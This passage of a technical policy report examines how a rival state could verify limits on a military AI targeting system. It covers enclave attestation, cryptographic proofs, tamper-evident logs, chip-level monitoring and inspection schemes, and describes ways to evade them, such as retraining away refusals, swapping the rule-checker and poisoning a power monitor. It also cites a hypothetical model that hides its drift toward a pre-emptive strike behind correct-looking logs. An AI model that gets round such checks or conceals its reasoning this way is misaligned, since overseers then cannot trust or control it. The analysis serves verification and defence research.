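The security gaps matter more. Jin and colleagues ran the language models on outside services, which the wrapper called over the internet. The enclave could prove that the wrapper made the call, but the user had to trust the service to run the right model. The wrapper's hash also did not cover the secret agent. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting the developer load only text instructions. The guardrail they tested, Llama Guard 3, is a model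 that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and it caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content. They warn against presenting proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

For a limit in the model's weights, B has to rely on tests, but A will not hand over the weights, and B will not hand over the questions in case A trains the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running such tests in an enclave that neither side can look into. The steps are as follows:

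1. The enclave creates an encryption key, and a signed report shows both sides that the key belongs to an enclave with approved software.
2. The model's owner and the auditor each encrypt their files for the enclave and send them in.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. A second signed report links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
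5. When the owner later puts the model into service in an enclave, that enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the log and refuses to continue if they differ.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion weights, and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) per second on four processor cores, compared with 2.04 on four cores outside it. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for such models, produced 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary cores and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expect a version with GPU enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as running the model normally.

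The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the experiment used a compressed version. It scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full model on the GPU. Part of this gap came from a difference in how much text each could process at once. An audit of the compressed model is therefore only approximate evidence about the full one. For a targeting system, B should insist that the tested file and the deployed file have the same hash.

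PAL\*M addresses the problem, identified by Scher and Thiergart, of proving that a deployed model is the one that went through the agreed training. The system, developed by Chantasantitam and colleagues, signs hashes of the original model, the training data and the resulting model. Fine-tuning three models of about 4 to 8 billion weights in an enclave took at most 2.3 percent longer with the hashing than without it. B could use this to check that A fine-tuned its model on an agreed set of refusals, but would still have to test whether the training had worked.

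In their measurements, answering a single question with Llama 3.1 took 43.3 seconds with a proof and 14.5 seconds without one, and nearly all the extra time went on hashing the weights. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with proof and 227 without. The added time was still only about 29 seconds because the system hashed the weights once for the whole session. A targeting server could do the hashing at start-up, before anyone needs a quick answer.

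### What today's chips can do

The first widely used enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single application, had little memory and needed specially written software. Newer processors protect a whole *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system. The owner of the physical computer can start and stop a virtual machine protected this way, called a *confidential virtual machine*, but is not supposed to be able to read its memory. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP.

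NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to GPUs. The GPU has its own secret key, produces its own signed report, and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor. A verifier has to check both the processor's report and the GPU's, because otherwise A could connect an unprotected GPU. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use confidential virtual machines for private AI services, and a user's app checks the server's report before sending any data. Gloria Z suggests that treaty inspectors could use much the same process.

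Confidential computing now works across several GPUs in a single server. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, had run models across eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs in confidential mode, with encrypted links between them. They did not measure traffic between servers. In April, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, had still described the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the technology's central limitation.

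They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their method is careful because they ran every workload on the same machine with the protection on and then off. Another study, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), measured the loss of speed for unmodified software on two other NVIDIA chips. The table gives the loss in each case.

| Workload | Loss in confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|
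| One B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, software as shipped | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| RTX Pro 6000, unmodified software | About 10% | *The Serialized Bridge* |
| B300, unmodified software | About 26% | *The Serialized Bridge* |

Both studies found that the GPU calculates as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode. The delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds for each command to the GPU in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in normal mode. They then imitated a model that needs about 181 commands for each step of its output. Sending the commands one by one made each step 2.4 times slower in confidential mode, but bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.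 According to *The Serialized Bridge*, the relative slowdown is growing with each generation because GPUs are getting faster and the protected connection is not keeping up.

A would have little reason to refuse attestation over a loss of a few percent. Producing each signed report adds about a second on Chantasantitam and colleagues' equipment. None of these measurements shows whether the protection holds, and Asad and Grunseid say they assume it does. Ansari judges that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before treaty inspectors could rely on them. In commercial use the attacker is usually a dishonest data-centre operator, whereas A owns the building, the server and the chip, and may have influence over the chip's manufacturer.

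### Proofs that need no trusted chip

With a cryptographic proof, B would not have to trust the chip. A would publish a *commitment* to its model, which, like a hash, prevents A from changing the model later without detection. For each output, A would then compute a proof that the committed model produces that output from the given input. B could check the proof on an ordinary computer without the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a *zero-knowledge proof*.

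Such proofs have been slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking AI outputs, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a faster system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference with a model of the same size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a much faster system, which proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. Its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, depending on the model and the length of the text.

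Sable has other drawbacks for use in a weapon. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that vary with the hardware and the workload, so there is no single correct result to prove. Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and A would have to use that version in the field. The whole-number version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. The proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

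FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, does hide the weights. According to Solberg, it has proved outputs from a model with about 400 billion weights, and its proofs are about a seventh the size of Sable's. But it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers one output token.

Speed would still limit what A could do with either system. If an officer signed as soon as a target appeared on the screen, the 60-second approval would expire before Sable finished a 4,096-token proof. The proof could therefore serve as evidence after a strike, but not as a condition for it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method. The server commits to all its intermediate results in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a sample of them. The check takes about 12 milliseconds, but it gives weaker assurance because a sample can miss a small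 alteration.

The rule-checker is better suited to a full proof than the model, because it performs only a signature check and a few comparisons, while the model performs billions of multiplications. A could prove that a given release command satisfied the rule without anyone having to trust a chip's report. The proof would still depend on the clock, the coordinates and the target number being correct. It would also cover only the commands that A chose to submit, so it could not show that A had fired no other missiles.

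### A second processor that watches the chip

An ordinary enclave report describes what the chip had loaded by the time it signed the report. Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor that would also monitor the chip as it works, as part of a design they call a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG.

The sealed enclosure would also contain the AI chip's memory, and one enclosure could hold several AI chips. The guarantee processor would monitor the traffic in and out, could read part of the chip's internal state, and would encrypt and sign whatever leaves the enclosure. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also burn out tiny fuses in the AI chip, disabling the chip permanently. The designers want to keep the fuse mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

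The devices could also exchange signed messages and combine their records. A data centre could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public, so that every state can inspect it.

A device could provide something close to a constraint layer by encrypting a model so that only certain other devices can decrypt it, and only with agreed safeguards in place. For example, A could train its targeting model on such devices and release it only to servers that also load the approved rule-checker. A copy of the encrypted file would then be useless on an unprotected computer. This method would not constrain a model that A had trained elsewhere.

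Petrie and colleagues' more speculative idea of building the device into a drone raises further problems. In A's case, the device might sign the hash of the drone's rule file before take-off. But a drone in combat may have no connection to a verifier, so any check on what happened during the flight would have to wait until the drone returned, and it might not return. The drone's enclave might also be insecure. Ansari cites tests that found continuing design flaws in TrustZone, the enclave technology for ARM processors, and warns against assuming that protection that works in a data centre will work on small devices outside it.

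Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG device, though Ansari considers it technically plausible. A single guarantee processor is easier to seal than security circuits spread across a chip, but it is a single point of failure. Nobody has published a measurement of how much passing all of the AI chip's traffic through this processor would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a high standard of physical security will take several years.

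### Reporting a violation or preventing it

A verification-only mechanism reports whether the prover is following a rule, while an enforcing mechanism stops the chip from breaking the rule. Petrie and colleagues' device could do either, depending on its firmware.

With either kind of hardware, the rule-checker blocks any release whose approval has expired, but A controls the server and can replace the rule-checker. If A did so on verification-only hardware, the server would continue to work, and B would find out from a report with the wrong hash or from a missing report. With enforcing hardware, the AI chip would not run without the approved rule-checker.

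Enforcing the constraints gives B more protection than only verifying them, but it exposes A to more risk. Ansari describes the offline licensing proposal, in which a GPU slows to 1 percent of its normal speed when its licence expires. If an international body issued the licences for A's targeting servers, a dispute or a technical fault could disable the servers during an attack. Verification-only hardware avoids that risk, but A can still break the rule if it accepts that B will notice.

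An ordinary enclave can also enforce a rule if someone withholds something the server needs. In commercial systems, the owner of a model can keep it encrypted and release the decryption key only after checking the server's report. This restrains the company that runs the server because someone else holds the key. A owns both the model and the server, so this arrangement would restrain A only if A gave the key to another party and kept no usable copy of the model.

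## What would audit logs add?

Attestation lets B learn which software A's server has loaded, but not what the server did afterwards. If a missile from A's battery hits a village, a valid attestation report on the rule-checker would not show whether an officer signed for that strike. An audit log could. For every proposed release, A's server would record the target number, the officer's signature, the rule-checker's decision, the command to the launcher and the time. Nobody outside A needs to read these entries during the war, but A must not be able to alter them undetected before outsiders read them.

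### Making a log tamper-evident

The basic tool is a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose A's log has 500 entries, and entry 212 records a release 75 seconds after the officer signed. If A changes "75" to "45", the hash of entry 212 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 213. A could update the copy, but that would change the hash of entry 213, so A would also have to update entry 214, and so on to the end of the log.

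A computer can do all this in a moment. *BioFirewall* (2026), a design for screening AI agents that work on genomes, uses a log of this kind. It acknowledges that anyone who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. They could also delete entries from the end. The first 480 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain, so a log that has lost its last 20 entries looks the same as one that never had them. Someone outside A's control has to hold the latest hash and the number of entries to detect either change.

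A could also copy the server's whole disk at noon, carry out an attack and then restore the copy, which would undo every later change to the log and everything else on the disk. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) recommends tying the log to something outside the disk, such as a hardware counter or an external witness. If the chip adds one to its counter for each entry and has no command for lowering it, the restored log would end at entry 480 while the counter stood at 481.

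The last step is to deposit the latest hash and the counter's value with an outside party, for example every hour. After that, A cannot alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch, though it still has up to an hour to alter the newest ones.

These ideas are well established. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces one family of such logs to a 1999 scheme by Schneier and Kelsey. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, now uses a related method across the internet.

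Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log of this type for AI agents, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, whether a human approved, what command ran and what changed as a result. It also records the information sources, the software versions and any other agent that delegated the task. The recorder takes the hashes of about 100 events and hashes them in pairs, repeating this with the results until one hash remains, a structure called a *Merkle tree*. An auditor can then use seven other hashes to confirm that an event belongs to a batch of 128 without seeing the other events. The recorder can also encrypt each event under its own key, so A could open three events out of a thousand for an auditor and keep the others closed.

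If A and B cannot agree on a custodian, the recorder can publish the combined hash on a public blockchain, a shared record designed so that no single party can change it. In tests on artificial workloads, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different verifiers, with no false alarms. Logging added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 events cost $2.30.

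A and B may not trust the same hash function either. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) suggests using two side by side, such as the Russian GOST standard and the American SHA-256. The combination remains secure as long as at least one of the two functions is secure.

Speed could be a bigger problem in battle. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing logging systems slow the computer down and lose a lot of data under heavy load, and presents Nitro, a faster system built to address this. If A's log had a gap in the middle of a large attack, B could not easily tell whether a fault or a deletion had caused it.

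A more basic limit is that Bindschaedler and colleagues' guarantee protects only entries written before an attacker takes over the machine. A owns its server from the first day, so B has no earlier period to rely on. The log helps B only if a part of the machine that A cannot alter, such as an enclave, writes the entries.

### Logs kept by the chip

The best-known proposal for logs on AI chips concerns the training of models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wanted states to be able to check that nobody was using large numbers of chips for a forbidden training run. The scheme has four steps:

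1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, its firmware, freezes the chip briefly and copies the model weights in its memory. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in different weights just before the copy.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. The owner keeps the copy itself, and the hash goes into memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and resumes work only when the server confirms receipt.
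3. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then produce a transcript that accounts for each hash.

The inspectors have to see the chips because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. Shavit argues that most such attacks leave damage that would be very hard to hide.

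Inspectors don't have to see every chip. A training run as large as the one behind Google's PaLM model would occupy about 82 NVIDIA H100 chips for a year. If an owner has 1,000 of these chips, about 8 percent of them would have taken part. If chips log a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those that took part would have logged at least one snapshot within a month. Each inspection therefore has about a 7.7 percent chance of finding evidence, and 29 inspections have about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.923^29). For an owner of 100,000 chips, the same chance requires about 2,980 inspections a year.

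A's targeting system would mostly escape this scheme. Shavit excludes small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, while acknowledging that these could cause harm, for example by producing vision models for terrorist drones. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it undetectably and run it on ordinary consumer chips. Shavit suggests that snapshots could also identify a model in use. On A's server, they would show B that the agreed model was in memory at many random moments during the year, rather than only when the server started up. The snapshots would not record what the model proposed or whether anyone approved it.

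In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a fuller log, in which the chip would sign a certificate for each piece of work. A certificate could confirm, for example, that a particular model produced a particular text from a particular input. Developers released a limited version as open-source software in 2023. Baker and colleagues also outline a way to stop the chip's owner from deleting certificates or failing to create them, but it depends on security features that they consider unlikely to be robust in current chips.

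Simpler on-chip records are not ready for a treaty either. Ansari classes on-chip counting of calculations as still needing research and development. NVIDIA's H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but the counters are meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement, only four of which include on-chip verification.

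*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes moving the log outside the chip, to a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor can later pick any hash and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. Passive optical splitters let the owner see every bit that goes to the verifier, so the two sides need not trust the same processor. The device is still only a design, though the researchers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It also depends on guards or cameras to ensure that no other cable or radio link carries data out of the building.

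A smaller version could sit on the cable between A's server and its missile launcher and hash every command that passes. Each command would then leave a trace even if A had replaced the rule-checker, as long as the launcher accepted commands only from that cable.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a cruder check on a real chip. A probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 measured the current while the chip did its declared work, which was answering questions and idling. A program learned that pattern and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. B could use such a probe to test whether a chip's log leaves out a training run. The probe would probably not reveal that A had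 removed the rule-checker, because the checker's signature check and few comparisons use almost no power.

All these methods cover only the chips that carry them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a verifier would need to monitor nearly all relevant clusters to be confident that nobody was running a forbidden model. Weapons are harder to monitor, since the computer may be a single chip inside a drone.

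### Black boxes and glass boxes

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a scheme that starts with the weapon instead of the chip. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which supports a ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Altmann restated the scheme for the website Lawfare in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

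Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself. Either a human or the onboard computer can control the same aircraft, and only the software differs. Armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one and the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could quickly load another version afterwards.

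Checking after an attack avoids having to prove that something is absent. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains that the treaty could require a human decision for each use of force, and the state would then show evidence of that decision. B would only have to know what happened in a particular attack, rather than everything A's drone could do. By the time anyone asks, the details of the attack may no longer have military value.

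The scheme would work as follows:

1. A "black box" at the control station records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The record runs from just before the choice of target until shortly after the order to attack. Another black box, on the weapon, records the launch or shot and its time. A keeps both records.
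2. A "glass box" at the control station stores a hash of the station's record and the time of the order. Its name refers to its design, since all parties know its hardware and software. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and time together a *use of force identifier*.
3. Immediately after the attack, the station sends the identifier to another glass box on the weapon, which also stores a hash of the weapon's own record and the time of firing. The order must have the earlier time, or it cannot have caused the shot. The identifier's presence on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.
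4. A treaty organisation collects the hashes and times during regular inspections or over a secure connection. The inspectors also check that the glass boxes work and that A has installed them properly.
5. Some months later, the organisation selects attacks at random, or because someone has raised a doubt, and asks A for the original records. Altmann expects the delay to be not much longer than a year.
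6. The organisation hashes the originals. If the results match the stored hashes, nobody has altered the records since the attack, and the organisation can examine whether a person chose the target and gave the order.

A drone that explodes on its target would destroy its own boxes. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This evidence would be weaker because all of it would come from equipment that A controls. Detailed rules for such weapons have not yet been written.

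Altmann considers the technology a minor obstacle. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, the necessary software is widely used, and the glass boxes would cost very little compared with the weapons. But nobody has tested the scheme against a state that wants to cheat, and Altmann lists a systematic study of cheating among the remaining work.

He also says that a stolen database of identifiers would give an enemy no useful intelligence. This is true of the hashes, but the times would show how often A attacks and at what hours. A could reduce the risk by handing over the identifiers weeks later, or by submitting one combined hash per day, but until the handover B would depend on the glass box alone to prevent changes.

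What a genuine record proves depends on the treaty's standard. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. An officer who signs for a target that A's language model proposed would satisfy A's 60-second rule but might well fail this stricter test.

The treaty organisation does not exist. In November 2026, the states party to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the group's draft text from that year would require the operation of such weapons to be traceable. This could imply a duty to keep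 records, but traceability within A's own armed forces would not give B access to them. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by lodging their hashes with a trusted intermediary, which could later confirm that a published recording is authentic.

### How many records to examine

If the organisation examines each record with probability *q*, and *n* attacks broke the rule, the chance that it examines at least one of those attacks is

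1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If there are 10 violations and the organisation has a 5 percent chance of examining each record, its chance of examining at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. If it examines 20 percent of the records, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

| Attacks that broke the rule | 1% of records examined | 5% examined | 20% examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
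| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore good at exposing repeated violations but would often miss a single one. If A made 2,000 attacks in a year, a 5 percent sample would mean examining 100 records, and a 20 percent sample 400.

Cankaya and colleagues start from a fixed number of checks instead. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. They calculate that if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks would detect this with 96 percent confidence, however many records there are. For A, 10 violations in 2,000 attacks are 0.5 percent, so 100 checks have about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one, close to the earlier result.

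Both formulas assume that inspectors recognise a violation when they examine it. If they recognise only half, because the video is unclear or the officer's role is ambiguous, the chance of catching any given violation falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the chance of catching at least one of 10 falls from 40 to about 22 percent.

Each violation must also have an independent chance of being selected. Suppose one of A's units committed all 10. If the organisation picks 5 percent of units and reads everything those units recorded, its chance of finding the violations is 5 percent rather than 40 percent. Sampling individual attacks from across the armed forces avoids this problem.

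A must also be unable to predict or influence which records are selected. It should lodge its hashes before anyone chooses the sample, or it could prepare clean records for the chosen attacks. To prevent either side from steering the choice, A and the organisation could each lodge the hash of a secret number, then reveal the numbers and combine them to decide which records to open. Cankaya and colleagues use joint "coin-flip" protocols in their device for a similar reason.

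Finally, A has to produce the records. A hash can't be used to prove anything about an attack if the original records are gone, and in wartime an enemy strike may really have destroyed the command post that held them. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do. The treaty would have to require A to keep a backup copy at another site, so that a claim of accidental loss becomes less believable each time A makes it.

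As well as selecting records at random, the organisation can demand the record of a specific attack if witnesses report it as suspicious. The chance that this record is examined is then 100 percent.

### Missing, false and misleading records

The largest gap in the arithmetic is the assumption that every attack is in the log. If A fires 10 missiles through a launcher with no glass box, the organisation could examine every record it holds and find nothing wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. It protects the events that reach the recorder, but cannot ensure that every event reaches it.

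The glass box on the weapon is a partial answer because it can detect a shot independently of the control station, which would reveal a shot with no earlier order. Gubrud and Altmann would also require states to register all their remotely operated weapons with the organisation. An inspector could then compare the number of missiles in a registered battery's store with the number of launches in its log. These measures don't help with a battery that A never registered.

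An authentic record can also contain false information. If the enemy jams A's satellite navigation, the log may place a strike 400 metres from where the missile landed. The hash will still match, because nobody has changed the coordinates since the server recorded them. A could also feed its own equipment false data, such as an old video of an empty field.

The operator, who owns the chip, can add false data while the verifier records what normal work looks like. Kimpson's experiment shows that a small amount can be enough to hide disguised training. Kimpson set the alarm's threshold from 340 five-second samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training, or 90 seconds' worth, reduced detection of one type of disguised training from 100 percent to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have noticed nothing. A test with undisguised training would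 not have exposed the problem either, because the monitor still caught more than 99 percent of it.

Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving who gave an order is difficult too. They propose using a camera and personal electronic keys to make forgery harder. A record of a single approval still would not show whether the officer had thought about the target, but a long log would offer some indirect evidence. If an officer approved 400 targets in a row, each within three seconds of its appearance, B would have good reason to doubt that anyone was deciding.

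The record may also look correct even when the model's reasoning is wrong. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a hypothetical command system that logs every authentication and confirmation from an ally as protocol requires, while the model internally discounts the ally's confirmation and moves towards a pre-emptive strike.

Logging the model's written reasoning might help, but Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and property concerns, and suppliers may forbid customers to record it. Their system logs hashes of the information the model used and of the software version. If A kept the originals, inspectors could rerun the same model on the same information, then change one detail, such as a vehicle's markings, to see how its proposal changed. Three of the eight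 proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include rerunning declared work, though Cankaya and colleagues note that exact repetition is difficult.

### Evidence from outside the log

B can also collect evidence that A does not control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that investigators should examine drones that have crashed or been shot down. Russia and Ukraine have each lost so many that wreckage is plentiful, and it may contain flight logs, altitude data, images and video. The lack of any means of receiving remote commands is strong evidence that a drone operated by itself. Kallenborn thinks a drone without a specialised AI chip probably could not have done so, but finding one proves little, since remotely controlled drones also use these chips to process images.

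Under the Altmann–Gubrud scheme, B could compare wreckage with A's log. Suppose B recovers one of A's drones with an empty missile rail and a flight log that shows a launch at 14:02. If the treaty organisation holds no identifier for that time, A would have to explain an unlogged attack. If there is an identifier, the organisation can ask for the original record and compare its video with the images from the wreck. B's data needs the same scrutiny, because B could plant a wreck or alter the drone's memory to discredit A.

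The conduct of an attack can also raise suspicion. Altmann mentions reactions that seem too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than A could plausibly have operators for. Kallenborn adds that sensors could measure the reaction times. Drones that change course together in response to events are more suspicious than a large number of drones alone, because A could have programmed a large number to follow fixed routes by satellite navigation. None of these signs proves a violation, but the organisation can use them to decide which records to request.

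In March 2021, a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's president of defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it. If the drone's operators had been part of a scheme like Altmann and Gubrud's, investigators could have asked them for the sealed record of that attack, which might have helped settle the dispute.

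Forensics also has limits. Kallenborn warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and that investigators know their components and software less well than those of commercial models. If each of A's unlogged attacks had a 2 percent chance of leaving B a readable drone, the same sampling formula gives B roughly an 18 percent chance of recovering at least one after 10 attacks and a 98 percent chance after 200. A would therefore find it much harder to hide a long campaign than a few attacks.

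## What stops a state from bypassing or disabling the constraints after the audit?

Logs and wreckage help B to find violations after an attack. B would much rather know beforehand that A had removed its rule-checker, but an audit only describes A's server on the day of the visit, and A could load different software the same evening. Küsters and Conradie admit this weakness in their own proposal. In *AI Verification*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt (2021) finds that inspections in general offer certainty only in the very short term.

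The danger is greatest in a crisis or a war, when A has the most to gain from dropping its limits. Arms-control specialists call a rapid move from compliance to unconstrained use a *breakout*. In general terms, A has six routes:

- It could load new software, such as a rule-checker without the 60-second limit.
- It could retrain the model's weights until a trained refusal disappears.
- It could replace the chip that carries the constraint with an unrestricted one.
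- It could give the weapon a second path for commands, which avoids the rule-checker.
- It could use weapons or computers that no inspector has ever seen.
- It could openly stop verification.

No safeguard closes all six. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can cheat any mechanism, and borrows a more modest standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. By that standard, verification is effective if it detects a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. A check that falls short of this can still discourage cheating if the violator can't be sure of escaping detection. Each safeguard should therefore be judged mainly by how long A could operate without limits before B noticed.

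### Inspecting only the parts that control the weapon

Armed forces are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read all the software in a weapon, and Mittelsteadt argues that this isn't necessary. A drone is a collection of subsystems for sensing, navigation, communication, targeting and firing, most of which don't affect whether a human decides on an attack. A and B would agree on a few subsystems to open to inspection, which Mittelsteadt calls *verification zones*. The rest, including the operating system, would be *quarantine zones*, which inspectors would assume contain AI.

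The inspectors then trace where the weapon's commands come from. If a command to fire can come from a quarantine zone, they have to assume an AI could send it. If such commands can come only from an open subsystem that leads back to a human operator, AI elsewhere in the drone cannot fire the weapon. The inspectors can establish this without access to the drone's fuel management.

Engineers can separate the zones physically by leaving out any wire or radio link between them. They can also use a *checkpoint*, a short program that every command to the weapon has to pass through. The checkpoint could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse an order to fire from the same source. A's rule-checker does a similar job. However, the checkpoint is a bottleneck and may slow the weapon down.

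This kind of inspection closes the second path, as long as the wiring stays as the inspectors found it. It also makes retrained weights less of a threat to A's approval rule, because the checkpoint blocks any unsigned release, whatever the model proposes. It doesn't help with a limit that exists only in the weights, such as a refusal to propose hospitals as targets, because the model would sit in a quarantine zone. A could also replace the checkpoint after the inspectors leave.

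As a cruder first check, Mittelsteadt suggests looking for AI chips. If the weapon-release subsystem neither contains nor connects to one, an AI probably does not control it. Inspectors who repeated the check on later visits might also notice a chip A had added. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and they may be fast enough for a small drone. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to recognise the many kinds of AI chip.

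Existing weapons are a bigger problem because many of their subsystems are too interconnected to divide this way. Mittelsteadt expects states would have to introduce the zones gradually, as they develop new weapons, and compares this to the decades the United States has needed to destroy its chemical weapons. Opening a subsystem to inspectors also gives a potential attacker more information about it, so A would be giving up some cybersecurity to increase B's confidence.

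### Detecting changes between visits

Inspectors could check whether A has altered the open subsystems by comparing hashes of their code from one visit to the next. Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device", fitted to the weapon, that would periodically hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. Nobody had built one for this purpose, and Mittelsteadt concedes that it would be somewhat invasive.

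The enclave on A's server could serve much the same purpose by repeatedly sending signed reports. If the chip is sound, the reports would reveal new software, and also retrained weights if the hash covers them, but not a second server that A had connected to the launcher.

Mittelsteadt's other proposal relies on Van Eck radiation, the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronic devices emit as they process code. A sensor on the weapon would learn the patterns that the approved software produces, then alert inspectors whenever it picked up an unfamiliar one. The signals are too garbled to show what a program does, so A's code would stay secret. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time.

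Monitoring is harder for a weapon in the field. The emissions change as a chip wears out, and power lines, radar jammers and stray fields can also affect them, so a drone might set off an alarm each time it entered new surroundings. AI models make monitoring harder still because they process such varied data. The sensor also needs the electronics to be free of radiation shielding, but A has good reason to shield its equipment from eavesdroppers.

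Small changes might escape the sensor. Extending the time a rule-checker accepts approvals from 60 seconds to 600 changes one number but not the instructions it runs, so its signals would probably stay almost the same. Retraining a model's weights without changing its size would probably also be hard to detect. The method seems better suited to detecting an entirely different program, including one that started after the chip had taken its hash. Mittelsteadt would treat an alarm as a reason to inspect again rather than as proof of cheating.

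### How often would the server have to report?

Suppose A's server sends B a signed report every day at noon, and A's technicians need two hours to convert the server to unconstrained use. If they start just after noon on Monday, they finish at about 14:00. B won't notice until Tuesday's report is wrong or missing, which gives A up to 22 hours of unconstrained use. In general, if reports arrive every *T* hours and conversion takes *c* hours, A has up to *T* − *c* hours, or none if conversion takes longer than the interval between reports.

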